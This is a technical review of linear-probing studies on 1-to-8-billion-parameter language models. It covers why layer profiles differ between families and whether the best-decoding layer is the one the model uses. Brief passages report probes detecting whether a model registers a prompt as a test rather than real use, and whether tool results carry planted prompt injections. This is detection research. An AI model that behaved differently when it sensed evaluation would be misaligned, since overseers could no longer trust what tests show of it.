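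The irregular profiles on new corpora are harder to interpret. They average over only nine corpora, and the Arabic one has just 209 essays. Kappa also tends to be low when nearly all essays have similar levels, even if the probe is fairly good. Some of the variation between layers may be noise, and a paired bootstrap that resamples whole corpora would show how much. The researchers suggest that Qwen3 4B changes from a linear to a non-linear representation of proficiency around layer 25, because linear regression does badly after that point. But ordinal and logistic regression are also linear, and with the random split their averages over all layers are within 0.02 of those of the neural networks. The late decline may come more from how linear regression was fitted than from the model.

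## Why models of the same size show different profiles

The clearest published contrast between two models of equal size concerns idioms. Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) took 20 plain sentences, such as "the dog is outside", and 20 idiomatic ones, such as "bite the bullet", and trained a logistic regression probe at every layer to tell them apart. In Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy rose steeply from the early to the middle layers and reached 0.975 at layers 12 to 16, the last five. In Gemma 3 1B, it peaked at 0.85 at layer 0 and was close to chance at the last layer. They conclude that models of equal capacity organise linguistic information "in fundamentally different ways".

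### The idiom contrast under closer inspection

With 40 sentences, an accuracy of 0.85 means 34 correct answers, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.71 to 0.93. The drop to chance, about 14 fewer correct answers, is hard to attribute to noise. How accuracy changed in between is less certain. Bollepally and colleagues say in their discussion that Gemma's accuracy declined steadily, but in their results they mention recoveries in some middle layers. At an accuracy of 0.7, the standard error is about three sentences, so the smaller changes may be noise.

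Gemma's high score for idioms at layer 0 must come from vocabulary or some other surface difference between the two lists. Bollepally and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens, so their layer-0 probe is a bag-of-words classifier, and whether a phrase is idiomatic depends on how its words combine. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case in Gemma 3. Some emotion-related features were easiest to decode in very early layers, but probes trained there did badly on later layers, which the paper attributes to surface cues such as sentence length. Gemma's falling curve for idioms may likewise show a surface cue fading with depth.

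The probes also received only 15 entries of each averaged vector, out of 2,048 in Llama and 1,152 in Gemma. Bollepally and colleagues chose these entries separately at each layer for their weight in the main principal components. This favours entries that vary most between sentences, whether or not the variation relates to idioms, so a falling curve may mean that the relevant information has moved to entries that vary less. With only 32 training sentences, a linear probe on 15 entries can also perfectly fit half of all possible labellings, so it can easily learn a boundary that fails on new sentences.

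Llama's high scores have a possible surface explanation as well. The tokenizers of both models normally put a special marker at the start of each text. Because attention works backwards only, the marker's vector at a given layer is the same for every text. If the average over $n$ tokens includes it, then

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{n}\,h_{\text{start}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=2}^{n} h_i$$

and the first term differs between texts only through their length. This term can be very large. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's vector becomes about 310 times as long as those of other tokens, as Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) report in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*. If Llama 3.2 1B behaves similarly, the entries that vary most between sentences may mainly encode how many tokens a sentence has. Bollepally and colleagues don't say whether they left the marker out. A classifier that sees only the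 number of tokens would show how much length could explain.

The last point of Gemma's curve needs a separate check. Before turning the final vector into token probabilities, both models rescale it by a step called RMSNorm:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_j = g_j\,\frac{h_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} h_k^2}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries and $g_j$ is a learned factor for entry $j$. Without these factors, the output would always have length $\sqrt{d}$, about 34 in Gemma 3 1B, however long the input was. Both models came from Hugging Face, whose Transformers library by default applies this step to the last vector it returns but not to the earlier ones. Bollepally and colleagues don't say whether they analysed the last vector before or after this step.

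The last vector appears to have been normalised. In Gemma, the distance between the average vectors of the two kinds of sentence was largest at layer 25 and fell sharply at layer 26, the last one. Normalisation alone could cause such a drop, because activation vectors in Gemma models are very long before they are normalised. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found that their average length grew from about 940 to 42,900 in a larger Gemma model with 46 layers. Normalisation would also change which 15 entries vary most, so it could affect the accuracy score at the last layer, but it can't explain the decline in earlier layers.

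A broader comparison of the same two models gives a different picture. Odonnat and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on whole vectors for 24 text classification tasks in many languages. These are the average accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | 60% depth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.5 | 56.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.3 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 56.1 | 55.5 |

Gemma is 2.5 points ahead of Llama at the last layer, where it did badly on idioms. Its score is also nearly the same at the two depths, so there is no general loss of decodable information towards the end. Leung's flat profile for plain sentiment and rising profile for negated sentiment also come from Gemma 3 1B. Together with the idiom result, they show three profile shapes in one model, so a profile describes a combination of feature, model and method.

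### Peak layers in different families

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, compared peak layers across three families. The feature was whether a prompt comes from a test of the model or from real use. These are the results for models between 1 and 8 billion parameters:

| Model | Relative depth of the peak | AUROC at the peak |
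|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.96 | 0.791 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.97 | 0.792 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.690 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.885 | 0.756 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.375 | 0.873 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.43 | 0.694 |

In the two 3-billion-parameter models, decodability peaks at depths more than half the network apart. However, all scores come from one split of one benchmark, with 200 prompts of each kind, and Manek gives no uncertainty intervals for the depth of the peak. Each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.025, so if a model's profile has a plateau, the highest score could fall almost anywhere on it.

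The probe is also unusual. Manek built it from 203 pairs of synthetic prompts, each with an answer such as "A" or "B" attached. Its direction is the difference between the average answer-token vectors of the two classes. To score a test prompt, Manek measured how far each token's vector lies along this direction and averaged the results. A layer therefore scores well only if the difference between answer tokens also appears in the tokens of ordinary prompts. A probe trained on the prompts themselves might peak at a different layer.

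This kind of probe may work less well in the middle layers of Qwen2.5. Very large entries in the middle-layer activations of Qwen2.5 1.5B easily distort the difference of class means. Li and Subramani found that the variance spreads over more directions again in the very last layers, which is where Manek's peaks lie in the 1.5B and 3B models. The late peaks may therefore mark the point where the probe begins to work properly. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 2 2B also peaks late, and its variance doesn't collapse into a few directions in the middle layers. Repeating the sweep with standardised activations would test whether the probe contributes to the late peaks in Qwen2.5.

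Manek's main claim is that the peak moves from late to early layers as models grow, but the earliest peaks are in Qwen2.5 models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, above the range covered here. The 14B model peaks at a relative depth of 0.021 in 48 layers, which is layer 1. Manek numbers layers from 1 and reads the vector before each layer runs, so this peak is at the input embedding. There, the answer token's vector depends only on which letter it is, so the probe cannot have learned to distinguish tests from real use. Its AUROC of 0.754 must come from the vocabulary of the test prompts. This result does not fit Manek's suggestion that larger models encode the distinction more abstractly, and similar surface cues may also have raised the smaller models' scores.

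In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect whether the latest tool result, such as an email or a web page, contains instructions planted by an attacker. The best layer also differed between models. It was layer 7 of 24 in Qwen3.5 2B, with an AUROC of 0.979, and layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5 9B, which is slightly above the size range. In Qwen3 8B, it was layer 25 of 36 when the training texts were in English.

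When Dong and colleagues trained the Qwen3 8B probes on English and Chinese texts together, the best layer was 34, compared with 25 for the first probe. The two probes had nearly the same AUROC on English test texts, 0.972 at layer 34 and 0.975 at layer 25. The peak moved by a quarter of the network's depth even though the model was the same. A difference of this size between two models is therefore weak evidence that they process the feature at different depths.

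Odonnat and colleagues found a more consistent difference between model families in peak depth. The best depth was about 70 per cent of the way through the layers in the three Qwen3 models and about 50 per cent in the three Llama 3 and three Gemma 3 models. This difference has little effect on accuracy, since reading every model at 60 per cent depth lowers accuracy by at most 0.7 points compared with reading each at its best depth. Some features show hardly any family difference. In Marín's study of wrong answers, accuracy rose and then fell with depth in all six models, including Llama, Gemma and Mistral.

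### Long vectors and the geometry of activations

Researchers have also compared families without probes, by measuring how activations spread out at each layer. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, use the participation ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{1}{K \sum_{i} q_i^2}$$

Here $q_i$ is the share of the total variance that lies along the $i$-th of $K$ principal directions. The ratio is 1 if the variance is equal in all directions and $1/K$ if all of it lies along one. In all eight Qwen, Llama and Mistral models examined, which had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the ratio fell to its minimum in the middle layers and rose again at the end. In the early layers, the ratio was high in the Qwen models but close to its minimum in the Llama and Mistral models.

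This seems to conflict with Li and Subramani, who found that the dimension of Llama's activations shrinks gradually with depth. The studies used different tokens. Chakraborty and colleagues pooled all tokens of their prompts, while Li and Subramani took one chosen word per example. In a text of 100 tokens, a first vector 310 times as long as the others accounts for 99.9 per cent of the total squared length, so the participation ratio carries almost no information about the other 99 tokens.

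The layer where the long vectors appear could also explain the early difference between families. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, Gahtan and colleagues found that the first token's vector is longest relative to the others at layer 2. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) places the jump in length at layer 4 in Qwen2.5 7B and at layer 7 in Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B. Qwen's early stretch of high dimension may just be the layers before this jump. If so, the family difference concerns one token, and we can infer little from it about how the models represent the rest of the text.

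Gahtan and colleagues' own measurements support this view. They averaged the token vectors of 10,000 web passages and measured how similarly each pair of layers arranges the passages, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of layers $i$ and $j$, and each layer has a similarity of 1 with itself, the effective depth that they define for a model with $L$ layers comes to

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} s_{ij}}$$

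This measure equals $L$ if the layers have nothing in common and 1 if they are all alike. Because each layer adds to a running sum, the measure is only $2L/(L+1)$, slightly less than 2, even when every layer adds completely unrelated material. The table shows how far each model falls below $2L/(L+1)$, in per cent, so a higher number means that the layers are more alike.

| Model | Plain average over tokens | Each token first scaled to length 1 | Largest first-token length relative to other tokens |
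|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 26.0 | 41.8 | 25 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 40.4 | 40.3 | 2.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 41.2 | 41.1 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 43.6 | 43.2 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 44.4 | 44.6 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.9 | 41.3 | 310 |
| Mistral 7B | 21.1 | 42.0 | 203 |

With plain averages, the models fall into clear family groups. When every token vector is scaled to the same length, all the models except Gemma 3 4B lie between 40 and 45 per cent. Only the figures for models with a very long first vector change, and Gemma 3 4B's changes most, from 2.2 to 30.8 per cent. These figures measure similarity between layers rather than decodability, so models with similar figures could still have different profiles for a given feature. But anyone who compares families using averaged vectors should scale the token vectors or drop the first one before looking for other causes.

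The normal growth of activations across layers can also distort comparisons between models. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) measured the average length of activation vectors at five layers of three models. Between the first and last of these layers, the average grew 8.8-fold in a Llama model, 3.7-fold in a Pythia model and 3.1-fold in GPT-J. The effect of a fixed regularisation penalty falls with the square of this growth, so without standardisation it would become about 77 times weaker in the Llama model but only 10 to 14 times weaker in the other two.

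### Architecture as a cause

Some differences between families probably remain after these effects of method are removed, but their causes are hard to identify. As Manek acknowledges, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models differ in architecture, tokenizer, training data and later tuning. Isolating the effect of one factor requires comparing models that differ only in that factor.

The closest thing to an experiment on normalisation used Gemma 3. Its layers normalise the outputs of attention and the MLP before adding them to the residual stream, and they also normalise attention's query and key vectors. Gahtan and colleagues switched off each kind of normalisation in the trained 4B model. Removing the output normalisation moved the model from 2.2 to 48.1 per cent below the reference, while removing the query and key normalisation moved it to 60.2 per cent above. Normalisation clearly affects how similar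 this model's layers are, but a trained model relies on its normalisation steps, so removing them doesn't show what a model trained without them would look like.

Gahtan and colleagues also measured the 4B architecture with random weights. All versions were 44 to 47 per cent below the reference, with or without the two steps, so Gemma's unusual value must arise during training. Short training runs of a 270-million-parameter version, which is below the size range covered here, didn't reproduce the value either. They suspect it depends on scale or on long training.

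Probe accuracy also depends on whether researchers read the activations before or after normalisation. Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on the vectors just after the normalisation step that precedes the MLP. At 60 per cent depth, these probes were 1.0 to 3.1 points more accurate than probes on the residual stream in all nine models. The choice can also change the shape of a profile. In Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy on the residual stream rises by 1.1 points between 60 per cent depth and the last layer, but after normalisation an intermediate layer gives higher accuracy than the last one.

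Very large activations are difficult to isolate by changing the architecture, because training tends to bring them back. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) trained models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate channel from which the model reads its output. The large values formed again in that channel, mostly on the start token. For layer profiles, it is easier to remove the affected tokens or entries before training the probe than to change the model.

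Profiles may also differ because some models use the same matrix to look up input tokens and to score output tokens. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) found that the output side has the most influence on such a matrix early in training, and that the first layers then contribute less to the prediction. This could change a profile at layer 0 and shortly after. Sharing alone can't explain the idiom contrast between Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, since both share the matrix, according to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026). In Qwen2.5, Manek's peaks are 0.96 and 0.97 for the 1.5B and 3B models, which share the matrix, and 0.56 for the 7B model, which doesn't. But the 7B model is also much wider than the 3B model and has eight fewer layers. Training a model twice with the same recipe, with and without sharing, would separate the effect of sharing from the effects of width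 and layer count.

Pythia 1B and Pythia 1.4B offer a good comparison for the number of layers, because they have 16 and 24 layers but both use vectors of 2,048 entries and saw the same training data. Gahtan and colleagues found them 23.0 and 26.0 per cent below the reference, so eight extra layers made little difference to the similarity between layers. Probing both models for the same features would show whether their profiles line up better by relative depth or by layer number. That matters for the idiom study because its Llama model has 16 layers and its Gemma model has 26.

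### Tokenizers, training data and random seeds

A tokenizer can affect a profile by changing how many tokens are averaged or which piece of a word a probe reads. *TokSuite* (2025) provides 14 models that differ only in their tokenizers and share the same architecture, training data and initial weights. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) notes that the set includes the tokenizers of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. A layer sweep over the three models with these tokenizers would directly test whether the tokenizer contributes to the differences between families. Rare or long words would suit this test better than short English phrases such as "bite the bullet", because all three tokenizers probably keep each word of such a phrase whole.

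Models of the same size are also trained on very different amounts of text. Li and Subramani list 300 billion training tokens for Pythia 6.9B, 4 trillion for OLMo 2 7B and 18 trillion for Qwen2.5 7B. In Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 2 7B, inflection was easy to decode from the earliest saved checkpoints onwards, while word identity became harder to decode as training went on. Two models with the same architecture but different amounts of training text could therefore have similar profiles for inflection and different ones for word identity.

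Instruction tuning is easier to study, because many models come in a base and a tuned version. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports the accuracy of syntax probes at the best layer, averaged over three runs of probe training. In Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy was 0.826 for the base version and 0.625 for the tuned one. In Gemma 4 E4B, the base version scored lower, with 0.569 against 0.660 for the tuned one. All the scores are multiples of 1/48, which suggests a test set of only 48 examples. With that many examples, the difference is a little over two standard errors for Llama and about one for Gemma. The scores also cover only the best layer, so they don't show whether tuning changes the shape of the profile.

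Dong and colleagues found a smaller difference with far more data. Their probes reached an AUROC of 0.964 in the base version of Qwen3 8B and 0.975 in the tuned version, so tuning evidently did not create the feature. The two versions received the conversations in different formats, so even this small gap may not be due to tuning.

*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects of later training on geometry. It measures how far the distances between token vectors depart from those in a tree, so lower scores are more tree-like. On programming problems, the last layer of Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.676 in the base version, 0.539 after instruction tuning and 0.438 in a version specialised for code. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.522, so the instruction-tuned Qwen model was closer to Llama than to its own base version.

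Under the formula Yang and colleagues give, the triangle inequality limits the measure to 0.5. Many of their reported values are higher, so they must have computed something else. The order of the Qwen versions may still be informative if the same code produced all the values, but it is weak evidence about decodability.

The most basic comparison is between models that differ only in random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training data. This comparison is needed to tell how much two profiles would differ by chance alone. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained ten models at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, all below the range covered here. Probes for seven features, including parts of speech and sentiment, gave similar scores across seeds. However, each probe read a weighted sum of all layers, so the result doesn't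 show whether the layer profiles were also similar. The probes learned these layer weights from the data, and comparing them between seeds would be an easy first check.

Van der Wal and colleagues also mention ten Llama 2 models of 7 billion parameters that another group trained with different seeds, but that group hasn't released the saved models. The best material in the 1-to-8-billion range is *DataDecide* (2025), a collection of models trained on 25 data mixtures. At 1 billion parameters, it includes three complete training runs with different seeds for every mixture. For some mixtures, the standard deviation in accuracy between seeds reached two percentage points on most benchmark tasks. A layer sweep over these 75 models could measure how much profiles vary between seeds and whether they vary more between data mixtures.

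## Whether the layer that decodes best is the layer the model relies on

The layer where a probe decodes a feature best may not be where the model computes or uses that feature, even if the peak falls at the same layer in every training run. Researchers often assume that it is, and edit the activations there when they want to change the model's behaviour. In the earlier thought experiment, layer 3 writes negation along a direction $d$. Suppose that layer 10 reads it and adjusts the next word, while neither the other layers nor the output step use it. Layers 11 to 20 happen to cancel unrelated material that the embedding left along $d$, which makes the signal cleaner. The probe's accuracy therefore climbs to a peak at layer 20, although the model computed the feature at layer 3 and used it at layer 10.

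The layer where decodability starts to rise is a better guide than the peak to where the model computes a feature, though it may only be the layer where attention copies a finished result from another token. No part of the layer-by-layer decodability profile is evidence of where the model uses the feature.

### Three ways to intervene

Ablation removes a direction from the activations and lets the rest of the model run. For a direction $d$ of length 1, the edited vector is

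$$h'_\ell = h_\ell - (d \cdot h_\ell)\,d$$

If ablating $d$ changes the output more than ablating a random direction does, the model probably relied on something along $d$. In the example, ablation after any of layers 3 to 9 changes the next word, and ablation after layer 10 or later has no effect. The effect of ablation would therefore drop at the layer that uses the feature, ten layers before the probe's peak.

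Activation patching copies a vector from one run of the model into another. Researchers might take the last token's vector at layer 8 from "the food was not wonderful", insert it into a run on "the food was wonderful", and check whether the model continues as if the food were bad. Patching doesn't require knowing the feature's direction, but it copies the whole vector, so it can't show which part changed the output.

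Steering adds a multiple of a direction $d$ to the activation at layer $\ell$, $h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha d$, to test whether this is enough to change the output. A change doesn't prove that the model normally uses $d$, since a large $\alpha$ can create activations that never occur in ordinary runs.

### Amnesic probing

In 2020, Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues showed that models encode linguistic properties even when the task they were trained on doesn't require them. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues directly tested whether BERT uses such properties by removing them from its vectors. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the directions it used, and repeated this with new probes on what remained until no linear probe did noticeably better than always giving the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the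 edited vectors. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

The table shows the results of removal at the last layer, in per cent. BERT's input included the words it had to predict, and it got 94 per cent of them right before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words right without the property | Words right without random directions |
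|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe can detect where phrases start quite well, but BERT's output step performs just as well without this information. The output step clearly depends on part of speech. For grammatical relations, the control does nearly as much damage as the real removal, because both remove 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors and leave very little information of any kind. This result is therefore weak evidence that the output step uses grammatical relations.

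Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with importance (rank correlation 0.085). But they compared only six properties, too few for even a correlation of 0.8 to be statistically significant. The phrase-boundary result is stronger evidence, since one clear case is enough to refute the claim that a model uses whatever a probe can decode. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached a similar conclusion in GPT-2 by switching off 96 of the model's 144 attention heads, chosen for their importance to one property at a time. The resulting damage to GPT-2's predictions did not increase with probe accuracy.

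In BERT, the layers where probes read part of speech accurately also did not fully match the layers where removing it did the most damage. When BERT had to guess a hidden word from its context, removal did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes were accurate only towards the last layers. When the word was visible, probes read part of speech with over 80 per cent accuracy at every layer, but removing it did the most damage at layer 11.

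A model may rely on a feature even if ablating it has little effect, because later layers can restore it. Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information at one of BERT's first seven layers, from every token except the special markers, while leaving the input words unmasked. Probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points, so those layers must have rebuilt the information from the markers or from traces that a linear probe can't read.

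### Who leaves when John promises Mary to leave

*Encoded but Not Decoded* tests whether models keep track of who performs the action in sentences like "John told Mary to leave", where Mary leaves, and "John promised Mary to leave", where John does. It uses 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German and measures accuracy in three ways. The first is the accuracy of the model's own answers, averaged over two question formats. The second applies the model's output step to each layer and takes the accuracy of the best layer. The third is the accuracy of the best linear probe from one training run. Guessing scores 0.5 on all three.

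| Model | Own answers | Output step, best layer | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.573 | 0.688 | 0.812 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | 0.510 | 0.583 | 0.625 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.562 | 0.604 | 0.604 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, instruction-tuned | 0.469 | 0.583 | 0.667 |

The probe beats the model's own answers by 0.24 in the base version of Llama, but by only 0.04 in the base version of Gemma. *Encoded but Not Decoded* treats the order of the three scores as a regularity across models, but the method is biased towards this order. The first score is an average, the second is the best across all layers, and the third is the best across all layers and five combinations of tokens. Because Llama has 16 layers, its third score is the best of at least 80 probes. If 80 probes guessed independently on 48 sentences, the best would score about 0.67, though the best of 80 related probes would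 score somewhat less.

Llama's 0.812 is well above that level, but the other three probe scores are not. The gap in Gemma may therefore be small because the probe found nothing, rather than because Gemma uses everything it encodes.

Even Llama's score may not mean that the model computes who leaves. A probe could simply have learned that "promised" goes with the first name. When the researchers held each verb out of training in turn, the probes for "promise"-type sentences failed in every model except the largest, Qwen3 14B. In Llama, the probes may therefore be detecting only which verb the sentence contains. The model would still be failing to infer the right person from the verb, but that is different from encoding the right answer and not outputting it.

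The study also patched vectors at the two names and the verb "leave". In the base version of Llama 3.2 1B, patching helped most at layer 9, close to the probe's peak at layer 7. In two instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, it helped most ten layers after the peak. The study patched only from the probe's peak to the last layer, so an earlier layer might have worked better. It tested steering along the probe's direction only in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, where steering corrected none of the model's wrong answers at any strength.

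### Wrong answers with a readable right answer

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied trivia questions that models of 1 to 8 billion parameters answered incorrectly, using eight models. They counted a failure as readable if, in the middle layers, the first token of the correct answer scored higher than up to eight incorrect alternatives of the same type. With a trained probe, 27 to 31 per cent of failures were readable, compared with 10 to 15 per cent for a probe trained on random labels.

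They then moved the final vector along the correct token's output vector, which the model uses to score that token, until the final vector's position in that direction was typical of the model's correct answers. This made the correct first token the highest-scoring one in 83 to 92 per cent of failures, while a random move of the same size did so in at most 0.6 per cent. However, the full answer was correct in only 30.5 to 38 per cent, because the model still had to complete it from the first token.

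The edit uses the correct answer and raises its score directly, so it would probably promote a wrong answer of the same type too. The high recovery rate is therefore not evidence that the model had the answer all along. Ruscio and Thompson also paired readable failures with unreadable ones that the model had lost by a similar margin. The readable failures recovered less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 points.

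In another experiment, they found questions that a model answered correctly in one phrasing and wrongly in another, then copied the last token's vector from the successful run into the failing one. At the layer where the correct answer was most readable, this worked far better than copying a vector from a different question, but not significantly better than copying at a random layer between 40 and 90 per cent of the model's depth.

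With 18 to 44 questions per model, this test could miss a moderate difference. The layer that decodes best may have a small advantage, since it was ahead in seven of the eight models and tied in the other, with an average lead of about 10 points. The comparison is also imperfect because Ruscio and Thompson used the middle of the range when they had not measured which layer decoded best for a given phrasing. They call these results provisional.

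Whether a patch changes the model's prediction depends on the token as well as the layer. A patch at the last token can work at any layer after the relevant information has arrived there, though at the final layer it just copies the other run's prediction. A patch at an earlier token, such as a name, works only until attention has carried the information to other tokens. Neither range of layers has to match the layers where a probe is most accurate.

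### How reading and steering change during training

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) followed Pythia models through training. Each prompt assigned one-word tasks to six entities, added distracting tokens, and asked for the task of one entity. In Pythia 1.4B, the gap in probe accuracy between the best and last layers grew steadily over seven checkpoints, to 0.317. At the end of training, the last layer scored about 0.38, so the best layer must have scored about 0.70.

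Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against concluding that the trained model finds the right task in the middle layers and loses it before the output. They give a counterexample to a related claim, that when the model answers wrongly, the output step loses whatever a probe can read. Let the correct answer $Z$ be 0 or 1, equally often. The last vector contains $Z$ exactly, and the model gives option 0 a score of $0$ and option 1 a score of $Z-2$. The second score is always negative, so the model always answers 0. On every error, a probe on the last vector gives the right answer. But the output step has not lost $Z$, because the second score is $-1$ when $Z=1$ and $-2$ when $Z=0$.

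They also compared a classifier trained on the last vector with one trained on the output scores. Neither was detectably better on the fully trained model's errors. This is only weak evidence that the scores keep all the information, because both classifiers were right less than 20 per cent of the time.

Steering results from the same model show that activations can be easy to steer at an earlier layer than the one where they become easy to decode. For wrong answers, the researchers pushed the activations towards the correct task, towards the task the probe predicted, or by the same amount in a random direction. The table gives the number of errors each push corrected.

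| Training step | Errors | Towards the correct task | Towards the probe's task | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

At step 8,000, steering towards the correct task already repaired 80 per cent of the errors, but steering towards the task the probe predicted repaired only 19 per cent. Most of the later improvement in probe-guided steering therefore probably comes from the probe predicting the correct task more often. Ravulapalli and Chadha leave this open because the saved counts don't show for which errors the probe's prediction was correct. The steered layer also differed between checkpoints.

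### Ablation in concept allocation zones

Henry found that the best place to remove a concept was after its allocation zone, the segment around a peak in the separation curve. In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT, the concept's direction persisted after the zone, and removing it there suppressed the concept about as much as removing it within the zone, while damage to other abilities was lowest in late layers. Before the main analysis, Henry had predicted that removing the concept in the middle of the zone would suppress it most for the least damage to unrelated predictions. Henry calls this redundant encoding, but a feature that one layer writes and later layers carry unchanged would produce the same result.

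The layer mattered more in Qwen and Gemma models. These are also newer than the other three families, so the difference may not come from how they store concepts. A companion paper using a larger set of 17 concepts rates the prediction as partially supported, because the zone matters as a region even though its peak is a poor choice of layer.

These ablations mostly measure how far apart the two classes of text remain at the last layer, rather than what the model writes. Henry points out that this is partly circular. The method finds layers where the class averages are far apart, then removes that same difference, so only the part of the effect that survives to the last layer is informative. In a small behavioural test, removing the concept directions changed next-token predictions in 27 of 28 models, but removing them at the peak layer was no more effective than removing them at matched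 control layers.

The same measure also favours late interventions, because fewer layers remain to restore the difference. In 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept, Henry found that a direction taken just after the zone suppressed the concept better than one from the peak. When the comparison controlled for depth, that number fell to 263, close to an even split. The layer after the zone seems to do better mainly because it is later.

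In Gemma 2, ablating one direction had little effect, but patching whole vectors restored the concept almost completely. A researcher who had tried only ablation could have wrongly concluded that the concept played no role.

### Choosing a layer for a detector or an intervention

A detector, such as one that flags answers likely to be wrong, can use a feature even if the model doesn't. It only has to work on new texts, so held-out accuracy is the right criterion, and the exact layer often matters little. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that AUROC on a set of trivia questions stayed within 0.01 of its maximum from three-eighths of the depth upward in a Llama and a Qwen model. Across three concepts and three models, the paper's chosen layer scored within 0.006 of the best one when the direction was chosen on one half of the held-out data and scored on the other.

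To choose a layer for an intervention, researchers need to test the intervention itself. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compared the best layers for probing and steering in three models that process sound and images as well as text. The best layer for probing lay between 29 and 100 per cent of the model's depth, while the best layer for steering was always between 48 and 74 per cent. The paper also tested a rule for predicting the steering layer from probe accuracy and the number of layers remaining. The rule was right for one model but off by nine layers for another, even though its thresholds had been tuned to each model.

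*Stories in Space* (2026) steered at a layer where its probes performed close to their best, but the effect faded within a few layers and the model's behaviour didn't change. Steering at a range of layers produced an effect that lasted to the output. Testing only one layer at a time could therefore wrongly suggest that a direction has no influence.

The best argument for layer profiles is that they still narrow the search. A probe that performs at chance at some layer gives no useful direction for steering there. The layer where probing works best can also be close to the best layer for steering, as in the base version of Llama 3.2 1B. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found both close and distant peaks in speech recognition models. For speakers' age in HuBERT, layers with better probes also tended to be better for steering, with a rank correlation of 0.64 and the probing and steering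 peaks one layer apart. For speakers' sex or gender in Whisper, the correlation was zero and the peaks were 14 layers apart.

The reply is correct but incomplete, because nobody can tell from the profile alone which of these cases applies. Skipping the test also saves little work when there is only one direction to try. Testing every layer of a 32-layer model on 200 prompts takes 6,400 runs, which is manageable for models of this size. A profile saves more work when researchers must also search over tokens, strengths and combinations of layers.
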